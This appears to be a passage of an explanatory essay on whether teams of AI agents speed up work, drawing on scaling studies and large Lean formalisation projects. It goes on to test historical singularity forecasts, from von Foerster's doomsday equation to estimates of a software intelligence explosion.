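A project led from Tsinghua University in Beijing suggests how much adding agents can speed up work in practice. Its software, FormaTheoria, translates published mathematics into the proof-checking language Lean. One theorem rested on a network of 30,298 statements, in which the longest chain of dependent statements had 458 layers. If every statement took equally long, even an unlimited number of agents would be only about 66 times faster than one. Working in parallel actually made the work 4.2 times faster, according to 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. One likely reason for the gap is that FormaTheoria makes any change that could affect the whole project separately, to avoid conflicts.

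The law describes how much faster a group can work, but the forecast is that larger groups will solve harder problems. Some problems are hard only because they take a long time, and a team that works 20 times faster can finish in a month what would take one agent 20 months. But if a problem depends on an idea that none of the agents can find, working faster will not help the team solve it.

### Teams with the same budget as one agent

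Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave teams and single agents equal budgets so that a team couldn't win just by doing more work. (This is not the Kim who studied debates inside reasoning models.) They tested 260 combinations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks, and either a single agent or one of four kinds of team. In the simplest kind of team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without comparing them. In the other three, a lead agent directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods.

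| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis gained most from using teams because it divides easily. One agent can follow the news while another reads company filings and a third works out the effects on the business. In Minecraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and placed six blocks. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, which takes no time, and another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third did necessary work. Across all the tasks and teams, the average change in performance was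 −0.3 per cent.

Teams rarely helped once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold is rough because the study had only six sets of tasks, and the effect behind it is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for that small number. If the threshold is right, teams become less useful for any given task as models improve, but better models could also attempt harder tasks on which a team would help again.

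Kim and colleagues also estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures. By their measure, errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, but only 4.4 when a lead agent checked the results before combining them. Failure rates on the tasks differed much less, at 63 per cent for separate agents, 54 per cent for teams with a leader and 53 per cent for a single agent. The growth in errors also did little to predict a team's success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other differences, such as how efficiently the agents worked. Checking does seem to contain mistakes, but the 17.2 figure greatly overstates how much worse unchecked teams performed.

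The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also limit what we can learn from it about very large groups. The agents in each trial shared only about 4,800 tokens, roughly the length of a magazine article, and no team had more than nine members. The number of conversation turns grew faster than the number of agents. On tasks that one agent finishes in seven turns, the study's formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents and about 400,000 for a thousand. The formula is unreliable that far beyond the small teams it was based on, but a very large group clearly can't work by having every agent talk to every other agent.

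Those models all date from 2025, and there are few controlled tests of team size with newer ones. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. This is evidence about token use, and it doesn't show whether eighty agents could build something that eight could not.

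Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how a larger team, of 16 agents, wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000 in computing. The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, which is a good test because any serious mistake in the compiler is likely to stop Linux from building or running. The team's success is consistent with the small losses that Kim and colleagues found in programming, because their tasks were single repairs, while a compiler has many parts that different agents can write.

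### Weak agents in a market

People chose the design of these teams. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) instead let a group of agents organise itself through a market, much as the economist Friedrich Hayek thought prices coordinate people who each know only a little. All the agents run on the same model, but each has its own instructions about when to act and what to do. At every step, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that completes the task collects the reward.

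Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 3 and a checker bids 4, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 to the system and receives 3 from the solver, for a profit of 1. The solver pays 3 and receives 4, and the checker pays 4 and receives 10. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4, and after enough losses it goes bankrupt. The solver then has nobody to sell to, so it starts losing money too. Successful agents produce slightly altered copies, while revised versions replace the bankrupt ones. Over many tasks, this process can select for useful steps without anyone judging each step separately.

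Qi and colleagues tested a market of agents on a set of mathematics problems, using a small model and limiting each agent to short answers. After training, the market averaged 43.9 per cent correct, below the 51.9 per cent of a single agent without the limits. Its best run rose from 15.9 to 57.0 per cent. On financial questions, the market averaged 52.5 per cent, against 45.0 per cent for a single agent, although each agent in the market could use only one of the four tools. When an agent with all four tools joined the market in a further test, it didn't drive out the single-tool agents.

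This is good evidence that incentives can replace a manager in a small group, but it is little evidence about large ones, because the most successful kinds of specialist had only about five to eight members each. The system also set every agent's bid when it entered. In a real market, agents would have to set their own bids, and *MarketBench* (2026) found that current agents don't know their own abilities well enough to do this reliably. Showing a model a short summary of its past results improved its estimates, but they were still far from accurate.

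### Two enormous proofs

The largest successes of agent teams so far are in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of agents running a model from Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1995, but his argument relied on centuries of mathematics that nobody had fully translated into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Anthropic reports that people expected the translation to take years. The agents finished it in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens, more than a million times the token budget of each trial in Kim and colleagues' study.

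Adding agents was not enough by itself. In the first attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements that people and agents can work on in parallel. An agent picks an open statement and proves it assuming that the statements below it are true, and other agents prove those. The last open statement was proved on the eleventh day, which completed the rest of the tree within seconds, up to Fermat's theorem.

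This is close to what Heylighen calls stigmergy, since the agents coordinated largely through what others had left on the tree. Coordinating this way also avoids most of the conversation that made Kim and colleagues' teams inefficient. An agent can use another agent's theorem by reading only its statement and ignoring the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

The proof checker, Lean, is just as important. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.99 per cent chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be only about 5 per cent. Lean rejects faulty proofs, so a mistake wastes some effort but doesn't spread. The agents could still waste days trying to prove something false, so they usually reviewed one another's statements before anyone started work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the last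 day: one reviewer argued that a false lemma was true and approved it, but another agent worked out a particular case and found that the lemma failed.

People gave the agents very little direction. They wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics, and occasionally commented on priorities, such as asking for one major theorem "to be done soon". But the agents followed a detailed published version of Wiles's argument and adapted some files from an existing project led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. Their work was also wasteful, since about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word.

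The second project had more people directing it. In October 2026, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About a hundred mathematicians had written the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages. Axiom says in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the plan they gave the agents at the start. The system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

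Together, the agents went line by line through the whole original proof, which no individual had ever read in full, and found 34 major errors, by 虎嗅网's count. One was in a 1986 argument for a theorem that the classification needs. An AI worked with two of the field's leading experts to prove a new theorem that filled the gap, building on a theory that one of them had published in 1976.

Even so, both projects mostly translated proofs that people had already found, unlike Alpöge and Claude's November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was new. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation. Neither project compared its group with a single agent. If 40 agents had worked on Fermat without ever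 waiting for each other, one agent could have done the same work in about 14 months. Using many agents saved time, but nobody has shown that it was necessary to solve the problem.

Anthropic's researchers also ran a smaller experiment that is closer to a planetary network. They connected agents from three ordinary personal subscriptions through Prove2Me, and in three days the agents formalised a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. Strangers could pool their agents in the same way without needing to trust one another's proofs, because Lean would check them.

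### Two million agents with nothing to solve

Moltbook, the social network that Evans and colleagues offer as a glimpse of an agent society, is far larger. It opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents may post, comment and vote. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents have other jobs, such as personal assistant or programmer, and take part on the side. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts the number of registered agents at over two million, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones, which had written over 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

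Some observers called Moltbook a possible "liftoff" moment for AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that a busy site can look social when it isn't, for example if thousands of agents react to the same popular post without answering one another. Better signs of social interaction would be agents that reply to each other repeatedly and conversations longer than a single exchange.

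Researchers disagree about how much the agents learn from each other. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the habits of their communities and enforced them on others. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* also found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities. But *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) argues that this apparent learning may be only a short-term reaction to the text in front of the agent. Individual agents have no lasting memory of their social interactions, although the site as a whole changes as they reuse and alter one another's posts.

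Both findings could be true. An agent that reads a page of popular posts will tend to write something similar, whether or not it remembers the page the next day. The models also learned from human forums, so it isn't surprising that they reproduce the patterns found there.

Agents without memory can still be collectively intelligent if they share a record, as ants do when they follow a trail of scent. The record has to favour good contributions, though. Prove2Me accepts a proof only if it passes Lean's check, so its agents nearly always build on sound work. Moltbook promotes posts that get votes, and a popular post may be true, false or meaningless. Its agents also have no common problem to solve, so nobody can say whether two million of them do better than two thousand would.

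### When more agents help

Few subjects have a checker as reliable as Lean, and with a less reliable one, improving the checker helps more, beyond a certain point, than adding any number of agents. Suppose one proposal in a thousand is right, and a checker accepts every right proposal but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If a thousand agents each made one proposal, about eleven would pass, and only one of those would be right. With a million agents, about eleven thousand would pass, and still only one in eleven would be right.

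More agents also stop helping when they all fail in the same way. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem in one half of a set, and no chance with the other half because it never produces the necessary idea. Ten copies working separately would solve about a third of the set, a hundred would solve about half, and a billion would still solve only half. Averaging people's correlated estimates has the same limit, but copies of one model probably share even more of their errors.

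More capable models may make a group of agents riskier. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a financial market and found that more capable models behaved more alike. Prices became more accurate when the models' shared reasoning was accurate, but the market did worse when they all had the same false information, because too few of them acted to correct it. A simulated market is a special case, but agents that advise hospitals or governments could fail together in a similar way.

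Mixing different models, the obvious remedy, has not worked very well so far. In a small further test by Kim and colleagues, mixed teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members. A weaker model adds different errors but not necessarily more knowledge. Agents that had read different hospitals' records, or run different experiments, would be more likely to have information the others lacked.

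In an afternoon, a million AI agents could propose a million treatments for a farmer's blighted maize. They could work separately, and a simulation might rule out most of the proposals with little effort. But if testing each remaining treatment takes a plot of land and a growing season, the farmer's country might manage to test only twenty. The result would then depend mainly on how well the agents chose those twenty, and if they were all copies of one model, they would probably all overlook the same treatments.

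## Whether growth that feeds on itself leads to a singularity

The forecast also depends on each gain in ability making the next one come sooner. Adding contributors doesn't guarantee this, because later problems may be harder than earlier ones. The best-known attempt to measure this kind of feedback is *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which calculated that if the world's population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would become infinite on about 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the calculation failed for reasons that are also relevant to newer forecasts of the same kind.

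### A single player against nature

As fruit flies multiply in a milk bottle, each extra fly leaves less for the others, so the growth rate falls and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a leader in cybernetics (the study of how systems regulate themselves), thought people were different because they can communicate. In game theory terms, animals that can't communicate are in a game with many players, where one player's gain is usually another's loss. People can form coalitions, and if these grow to include everyone, humanity becomes a single player whose only opponent is nature. A larger population then makes that player stronger, so the growth rate rises with population. This argument is close to the idea of a global brain, which Heylighen wrote about decades later.

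The usual equation for population growth is dN/dt = aN, where N is the number of people and a is the growth rate. If a is constant, growth is exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues changed only the growth rate, letting it rise with population as a = a₀N^(1/k), and fitted a₀ and k to the data. The best value of k was 0.99, close enough to 1 to simplify the equation to dN/dt = a₀N².

This equation is easiest to solve by following 1/N instead of N. By the chain rule, 1/N changes at a rate of −(1/N²) × dN/dt, which equals −a₀. So 1/N falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on a definite date t₀, when N becomes infinite. Before that date, N = 1/(a₀(t₀ − t)), which is a hyperbola.

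To find the date, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out those that seemed to be copied from others. In the best fit, population equals 179 billion divided by the 0.99 power of the number of years left until t₀, which is 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent. Under the formula, each doubling takes roughly half the time remaining, so one starting in 1960 would take about 33 years. By their reckoning, Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

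They also ran the formula backwards for fun, and it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. So the formula can give absurd results outside the twenty centuries it fits so well.

The exact day, which was also von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. Although 0.87 of a year falls in mid-November, an error of 5.5 years makes the day meaningless. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) repeats a contemporary report that he looked near the middle of the range for a suitable date and found a Friday the 13th.

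It is less clear how seriously he meant the rest. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article without breaking character, and never wrote about population again. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and says he wanted to show that it is hopeless to extrapolate a fixed model of a system that can regulate itself, and to persuade people to do something about population growth. The last part of the article supports this reading by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family.

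### Why the curve broke

For three decades the formula did remarkably well:

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2016 | 17 billion | 7.5 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |

Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) says population began to fall behind the formula in about 1993. Even if doomsday is moved to 2032, the latest date within the margin of error, the formula gives about 33 billion people for today. The United Nations figure is around 8.3 billion, as DeGeurin (2026) reports in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

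The growth rate departed from the formula long before the totals did. In *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), Shendruk points out that growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the article appeared. Population was then growing by more than 2 per cent a year, while the formula implied about 1.6. By 1990 the formula required 2.7 per cent, but the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8. The totals still agreed for decades because growth was first faster than the formula implied and later slower. Anyone checking only the totals in 1990 would have concluded that the law still held.

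Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula passed that limit in the spring of 2025, when it would have required every woman and girl alive to have twins. But actual growth had slowed long before then. By the dates in *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population took 121 years to grow from one to two billion and 48 years to grow from two to four billion. If growth had been hyperbolic, the next doubling would have taken about 24 years, but it took another 48. Meanwhile, the average number of children per woman fell from five to 2.2.

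*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the population biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation but a little unfair to von Foerster's article, whose "peoplo-stat" called for halving the birth rate. The rate has since fallen by about that much without central control. In November 1960 a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia with two teenage daughters read about the article and wrote to von Foerster. In the letter, which MacEachern found in von Foerster's papers, she argued that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and her forecast proved better than the equation's.

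The technical progress that made population grow also brought the health, schooling and contraception that later slowed its growth. A feedback loop can therefore produce the change that ends it, and a curve fitted only to the years before that change does not show it coming.

Some of the doubt is about whether population growth followed a single law for two thousand years. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population curve with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, multiplying the population by 2.7 every 2,800 years, and then gradually sped up. Around 1700 it switched to a much steeper hyperbola, which fits until 2000 and would reach infinity in 2030. If the earlier pattern had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial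 Revolution and fossil fuels, partly because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population for the next three centuries.

If that is right, the hyperbola describes the spread of industry, not a permanent property of people who communicate. The economist Javier Birchenall made a similar point in *Science* in October 2026, calling the equation's failure "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

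Yakovenko also explains why the curve had to bend. On a hyperbola, the time the population takes to double shrinks in proportion to the years left before it would become infinite, and he argues that this time can't become much shorter than a human life. His own curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030. This explanation is weaker than his account of the past. His curve has the growth rate peaking at about 1.6 per cent in 1998, three decades after the real peak and well below it. The UN's count is already above his maximum, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. UN forecasters expect a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s. An analysis in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) suggests that births have probably fallen below the level that keeps a population constant, but the population can keep growing for decades while a large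 young generation has children.

### From people to "human potential"

The global brain forecast inherited this hyperbola. Heylighen takes two equations from the Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev and his colleagues, in which N is population and T is the level of technology:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, technology can support bT people, and population grows until it reaches that number. In the second, technology improves faster when there is more of it to build on and when more people are looking for improvements. If population stays close to the limit, N is about bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². This has the same form as von Foerster's equation, so T also goes to infinity. Heylighen reports that the two equations account for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962.

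The model improves on von Foerster's by explaining how a larger population helps growth, but like his, it fails because it assumes that people will always have more children when they can feed them. Heylighen responds by shifting to "human potential", as he proposed in his case for the global brain. Healthier and better educated people innovate more, which in turn improves their health and education. He therefore expects technology to keep growing hyperbolically and the speed of innovation to become practically infinite around 2040, give or take a decade or two.

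A quantity that nobody has measured can't support a growth law, because the shape of its curve depends on the scale. Suppose someone scores human potential at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive decades, which is steady growth. Someone else defines it as 1 divided by (5 minus the first score). The same four decades now score 0.25, 0.33, 0.5 and 1, and the fifth would be infinite, although nothing about the people has changed. Population doesn't have this problem, because everyone who counts people will get roughly the same number.

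The parts of human potential that we can measure don't seem to be growing hyperbolically either. The share of adults who can read can't exceed 100 per cent, and in the countries where people live longest, life expectancy has risen by at most a few months a year. Heylighen suggested a better test, measuring technology through productivity. Economists have done that, and their results don't support his claim.

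### Choosing the milestones

Other forecasters count turning points in history instead of people. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted the time between successive great milestones, which shrinks from billions of years to decades. He called this pattern exponential and expected a singularity in 2045.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, refitted one of Kurzweil's lists of milestones and found that it follows a hyperbola much more closely. Kurzweil had taken the list from the physicist Theodore Modis, and its 27 milestones run from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet. On the fitted curve, the number of milestones per year is about two divided by the number of years left until 2029, which gives roughly one per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the time of Christ. Korotayev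 then fitted a separate list of 20 turning points by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had used none of the same sources, and got 2027 instead of 2029. Each hyperbola accounts for over 99.8 per cent of the variation.

Korotayev writes that he seriously doubted how both men chose and dated their events, but took the lists seriously because they agreed. The agreement has a simpler explanation. If a historian picks one milestone each time the distance from the present halves, at 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, the gap after each milestone is half its age. The number of milestones per year is then exactly two divided by the number of years before the present, which puts the singularity on the day the historian is writing, whether in 2000 or 1500. Korotayev's fitted constant was 2.054, and his singularity dates are within about thirty years of when the lists were made.

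People tend to divide recent history more finely. Modis's list has two milestones in the second half of the twentieth century and none between the early Muslim conquests and the Renaissance. The two lists also have little in common for most of the period between the first complex animals and modern humans. If different events produce the same curve, the curve may reflect how people choose events rather than how fast the world changes.

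Modis himself rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. His method assumes that all the milestones are equally important, which is a matter of judgement. He also argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, whose early part is easy to mistake for runaway growth. When he fitted an S-curve to his milestones in 2002, the curve implied that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline. This is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's extrapolation, but not to accept Modis's. He also inferred from the S-curve that the universe is about halfway through its life, but 27 hand-picked events are far too little evidence for that.

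Heylighen's list of singularity dates also includes one from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who extrapolated population and financial data in 2001. Together with the later fits, the dates are:

| Source | What it extrapolates | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Machine intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | World population | 2026.87 ± 5.5 |
| Korotayev | Panov's milestones | 2027 |
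| Korotayev | Modis's milestones | 2029 |
| Yakovenko | World population from 1700 to 2000 | 2030 (but he expects a peak) |
| Heylighen | Judgement based on earlier dates | About 2040 |
| Kurzweil | Trends in technology | 2045 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Population, economic and financial data | 2052 ± 10 |

The dates are fairly close together, but they aren't independent. Three of them rely at least partly on world population, two on milestones chosen with hindsight, and Heylighen's on other people's estimates. Korotayev doesn't expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029, and one of his reasons is that population has already stopped following the same curve.

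### When feedback runs away

Economists describe the growth of technology with an equation that covers all these cases:

dA/dt = c·L^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology and L is the effort going into research. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the effect of adding researchers. It equals 1 if doubling the researchers doubles the discoveries, and is less than 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) gives the effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is positive if past discoveries provide useful tools and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

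Suppose research effort L grows in proportion to technology A. The right-hand side then becomes a constant times A^(λ+φ). If λ + φ is 1, growth is exponential. If the sum is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. If it is less than 1, technology keeps improving but the growth rate falls.

Growth that feeds on itself can still take centuries to run away. If technology now grows at a rate g, the time left until it becomes infinite is 1/((λ + φ − 1) × g). With growth of 2 per cent a year, that is 50 years if the exponents add up to 2, 100 years if they add up to 1.5 and 500 years if they add up to 1.1. Five centuries would leave plenty of time for changes in families, governments or the climate to alter the conditions behind the growth.

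Both exponents are 1 in Korotayev's equations, so they sum to 2. Research effort also keeps pace with technology in these equations, because better farming fed more people and every person was a potential inventor. That link between technology and research effort broke when families became smaller. Governments and companies have since increased research by moving a larger share of the workforce into it, but that share can't grow forever. AI agents could restore the link if they worked as researchers and their numbers grew with technology.

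### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how past discoveries affect new ones in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They calculated research productivity by dividing US productivity growth by the amount of research behind it. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold while growth had slowed, so each unit of research produced about one forty-first as much growth as before. On average, research productivity halved every 13 years. It also fell in research on crop yields, medicine and computer chips, so the national figure doesn't just reflect a shift towards harder subjects.

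Their result implies a value for φ. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while the economy's productivity rose by about 1.6 per cent, so each 1 per cent improvement in technology made further growth about 3.1 per cent harder. If λ is 1, φ is then about −2.1 and the sum of the exponents is −1.1, far below the 1 that runaway growth must exceed. Even if research effort grew in proportion to productivity, productivity would rise only about as fast as the square root of time. Allowing for duplicated work changes these numbers but still leaves the sum below 1.

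The result for chips is very different. Their density rose by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7, so each 1 per cent improvement made the next only 0.2 per cent harder. That puts φ at about 0.8 and the sum at 1.8, well above the threshold. Chip density still didn't grow explosively, because the eighteenfold rise in research that Thorstad cites was far smaller than the rise in density. The study's findings are therefore a serious obstacle to the claim that the whole economy will explode, but they give some support to the claim that computing will. The two values of φ aren't directly comparable, because a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful.

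In "Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas" (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues question what the decline means. They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that researchers were producing more patents each. The link between patents and growth was fairly stable, but growth unrelated to patenting had weakened. If they are right, the obstacle lies partly outside research, and faster research would remove less of it than the equation suggests. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms also file them to keep competitors away.

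### Is the world economy heading for infinity?

The best statistical case for hyperbolic growth is "Modeling the Human Trajectory" (2020) by David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It fits a growth equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Unlike von Foerster's equation, this one includes random shocks, so it gives a range of possible futures. In the best fit, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy to the power 0.55, so each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 per cent. The median date at which the model's output becomes infinite is 2047.

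Roodman didn't believe that output would become infinite. He took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and noted that when the model includes natural resources, the modeled economy can also collapse.

The world economy is already growing more slowly than his curve requires, much as population was falling short of von Foerster's curve by 1990. Leaving the shocks aside, an exponent of 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 require an annual growth rate of 1 divided by (0.55 × the years left), or about 6.5 per cent in 2019 and 8.7 per cent in 2026. The world economy grows by about 3 per cent a year, as it did several decades ago. A sudden acceleration could still bring it back to the curve, since industrialisation did something similar, but the trend of the past fifty years gives no reason to expect one.

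The older figures in the 12,000-year record are also weak. Nobody recorded the world's output in 5000 BCE, so scholars mostly estimate it by multiplying a rough guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. Before about 1700, the economic hyperbola is therefore largely the population hyperbola again. Ben Garfinkel argued in "Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?" (2020) that such figures can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly or stayed steady for a few long periods with abrupt changes between them. Forecasting a date depends on smooth acceleration, because a history of abrupt changes would show only that another is possible.

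In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looks for signs of an approaching singularity in modern data. He starts from the idea that computing becomes cheaper much faster than anything else. The effect on growth depends on how easily computing can replace labour and other inputs. If it can replace almost all of them, it makes up a growing share of the economy and raises the overall growth rate. If it can't, the economy comes to depend on whatever is still scarce. A farmer with unlimited free computing would still need land, water and seed, and the price of her maize would mostly reflect their cost.

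Nordhaus derived seven tests from this model, including whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether more income is going to the owners of capital. Only two pointed towards a singularity: capital was receiving a rising share of income, and information technology made up a rising share of capital. Even these trends were so slow that they would take about a century to produce explosive growth. Productivity growth, which should show the effects most directly, wasn't accelerating.

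His data end before language models came into wide use, so the tests provide little evidence about what such systems could do. They are still useful because he chose them in advance and anyone can repeat them. If a planetary network began runaway growth, it should eventually raise productivity growth, although it might accelerate inside a few laboratories for some time before much of the effect appeared in the national accounts.

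## Whether AI research by AI makes progress accelerate

In "1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled" (2019), the American blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI could restore an old link between wealth and invention. Prosperity once produced more inventors because better-fed populations grew, but that link broke when families became smaller. Machines such as tractors replaced much of the labour that a growing population would have supplied, but they couldn't do research, so wealth no longer produced researchers at the old rate. With capable AI, a company could buy chips, run AI researchers on them, and use the money from their discoveries to buy more chips. Alexander credits most of the good ideas in the essay to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

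AI researchers wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people to speed up progress, because a company could copy them as fast as it could find chips to run them. If its agents find a way to run the same model with half the computing, the company can run twice as many agents on the chips it already owns. This software feedback loop could run faster than any other part of the economy, because nobody has to build a factory first.

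### How strong the feedback has to be

When technology helps produce more technology, its growth rate keeps rising only if λ + φ is greater than 1, where λ is the effect of adding researchers and φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. This condition assumes that research effort grows in proportion to technology. Software would meet that assumption if AI agents did all the research, because doubling the software's efficiency would double the number of agents.

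Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If the exponents add up to 1.1, each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after about 7.5 years. If they add up to 0.9, each doubling takes 7 per cent longer and growth slows down:

| λ + φ | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Billionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.7 years | 5.6 years | 6.5 years |
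| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 21 years | 49 years |

Reaching the threshold makes little difference to the first thousandfold gain. Software that fell short would still improve a thousandfold in seven years, which most people would consider explosive. The difference becomes enormous later, but by then the software may be close to a limit like the one on matrix multiplication.

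Six months is a realistic starting point for the time AI efficiency takes to double. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about six each year, so efficiency doubles roughly every 4.6 months. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. He has access to figures that outsiders have to guess.

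Fast progress doesn't show whether the feedback is strong enough, because companies were also adding researchers and chips. In "Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?" (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a number r, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort behind it. If research effort also grew sixfold a year, r would be exactly 1. Since r equals λ/(1 − φ), it is above 1 whenever λ + φ is. Eth and Davidson concluded from past progress in several kinds of software that r could well be above 1. Later that year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1, that range puts λ + φ between −0.5 and 1.7, which includes both a rapid explosion and a quick slowdown.

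The estimates may also be too high. Some improvements to algorithms help large models much more than small ones, and companies have been building larger models every year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new ones look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company had used the new algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The smaller figure is the right one for a software loop, because the supply of chips hardly changes during the loop.

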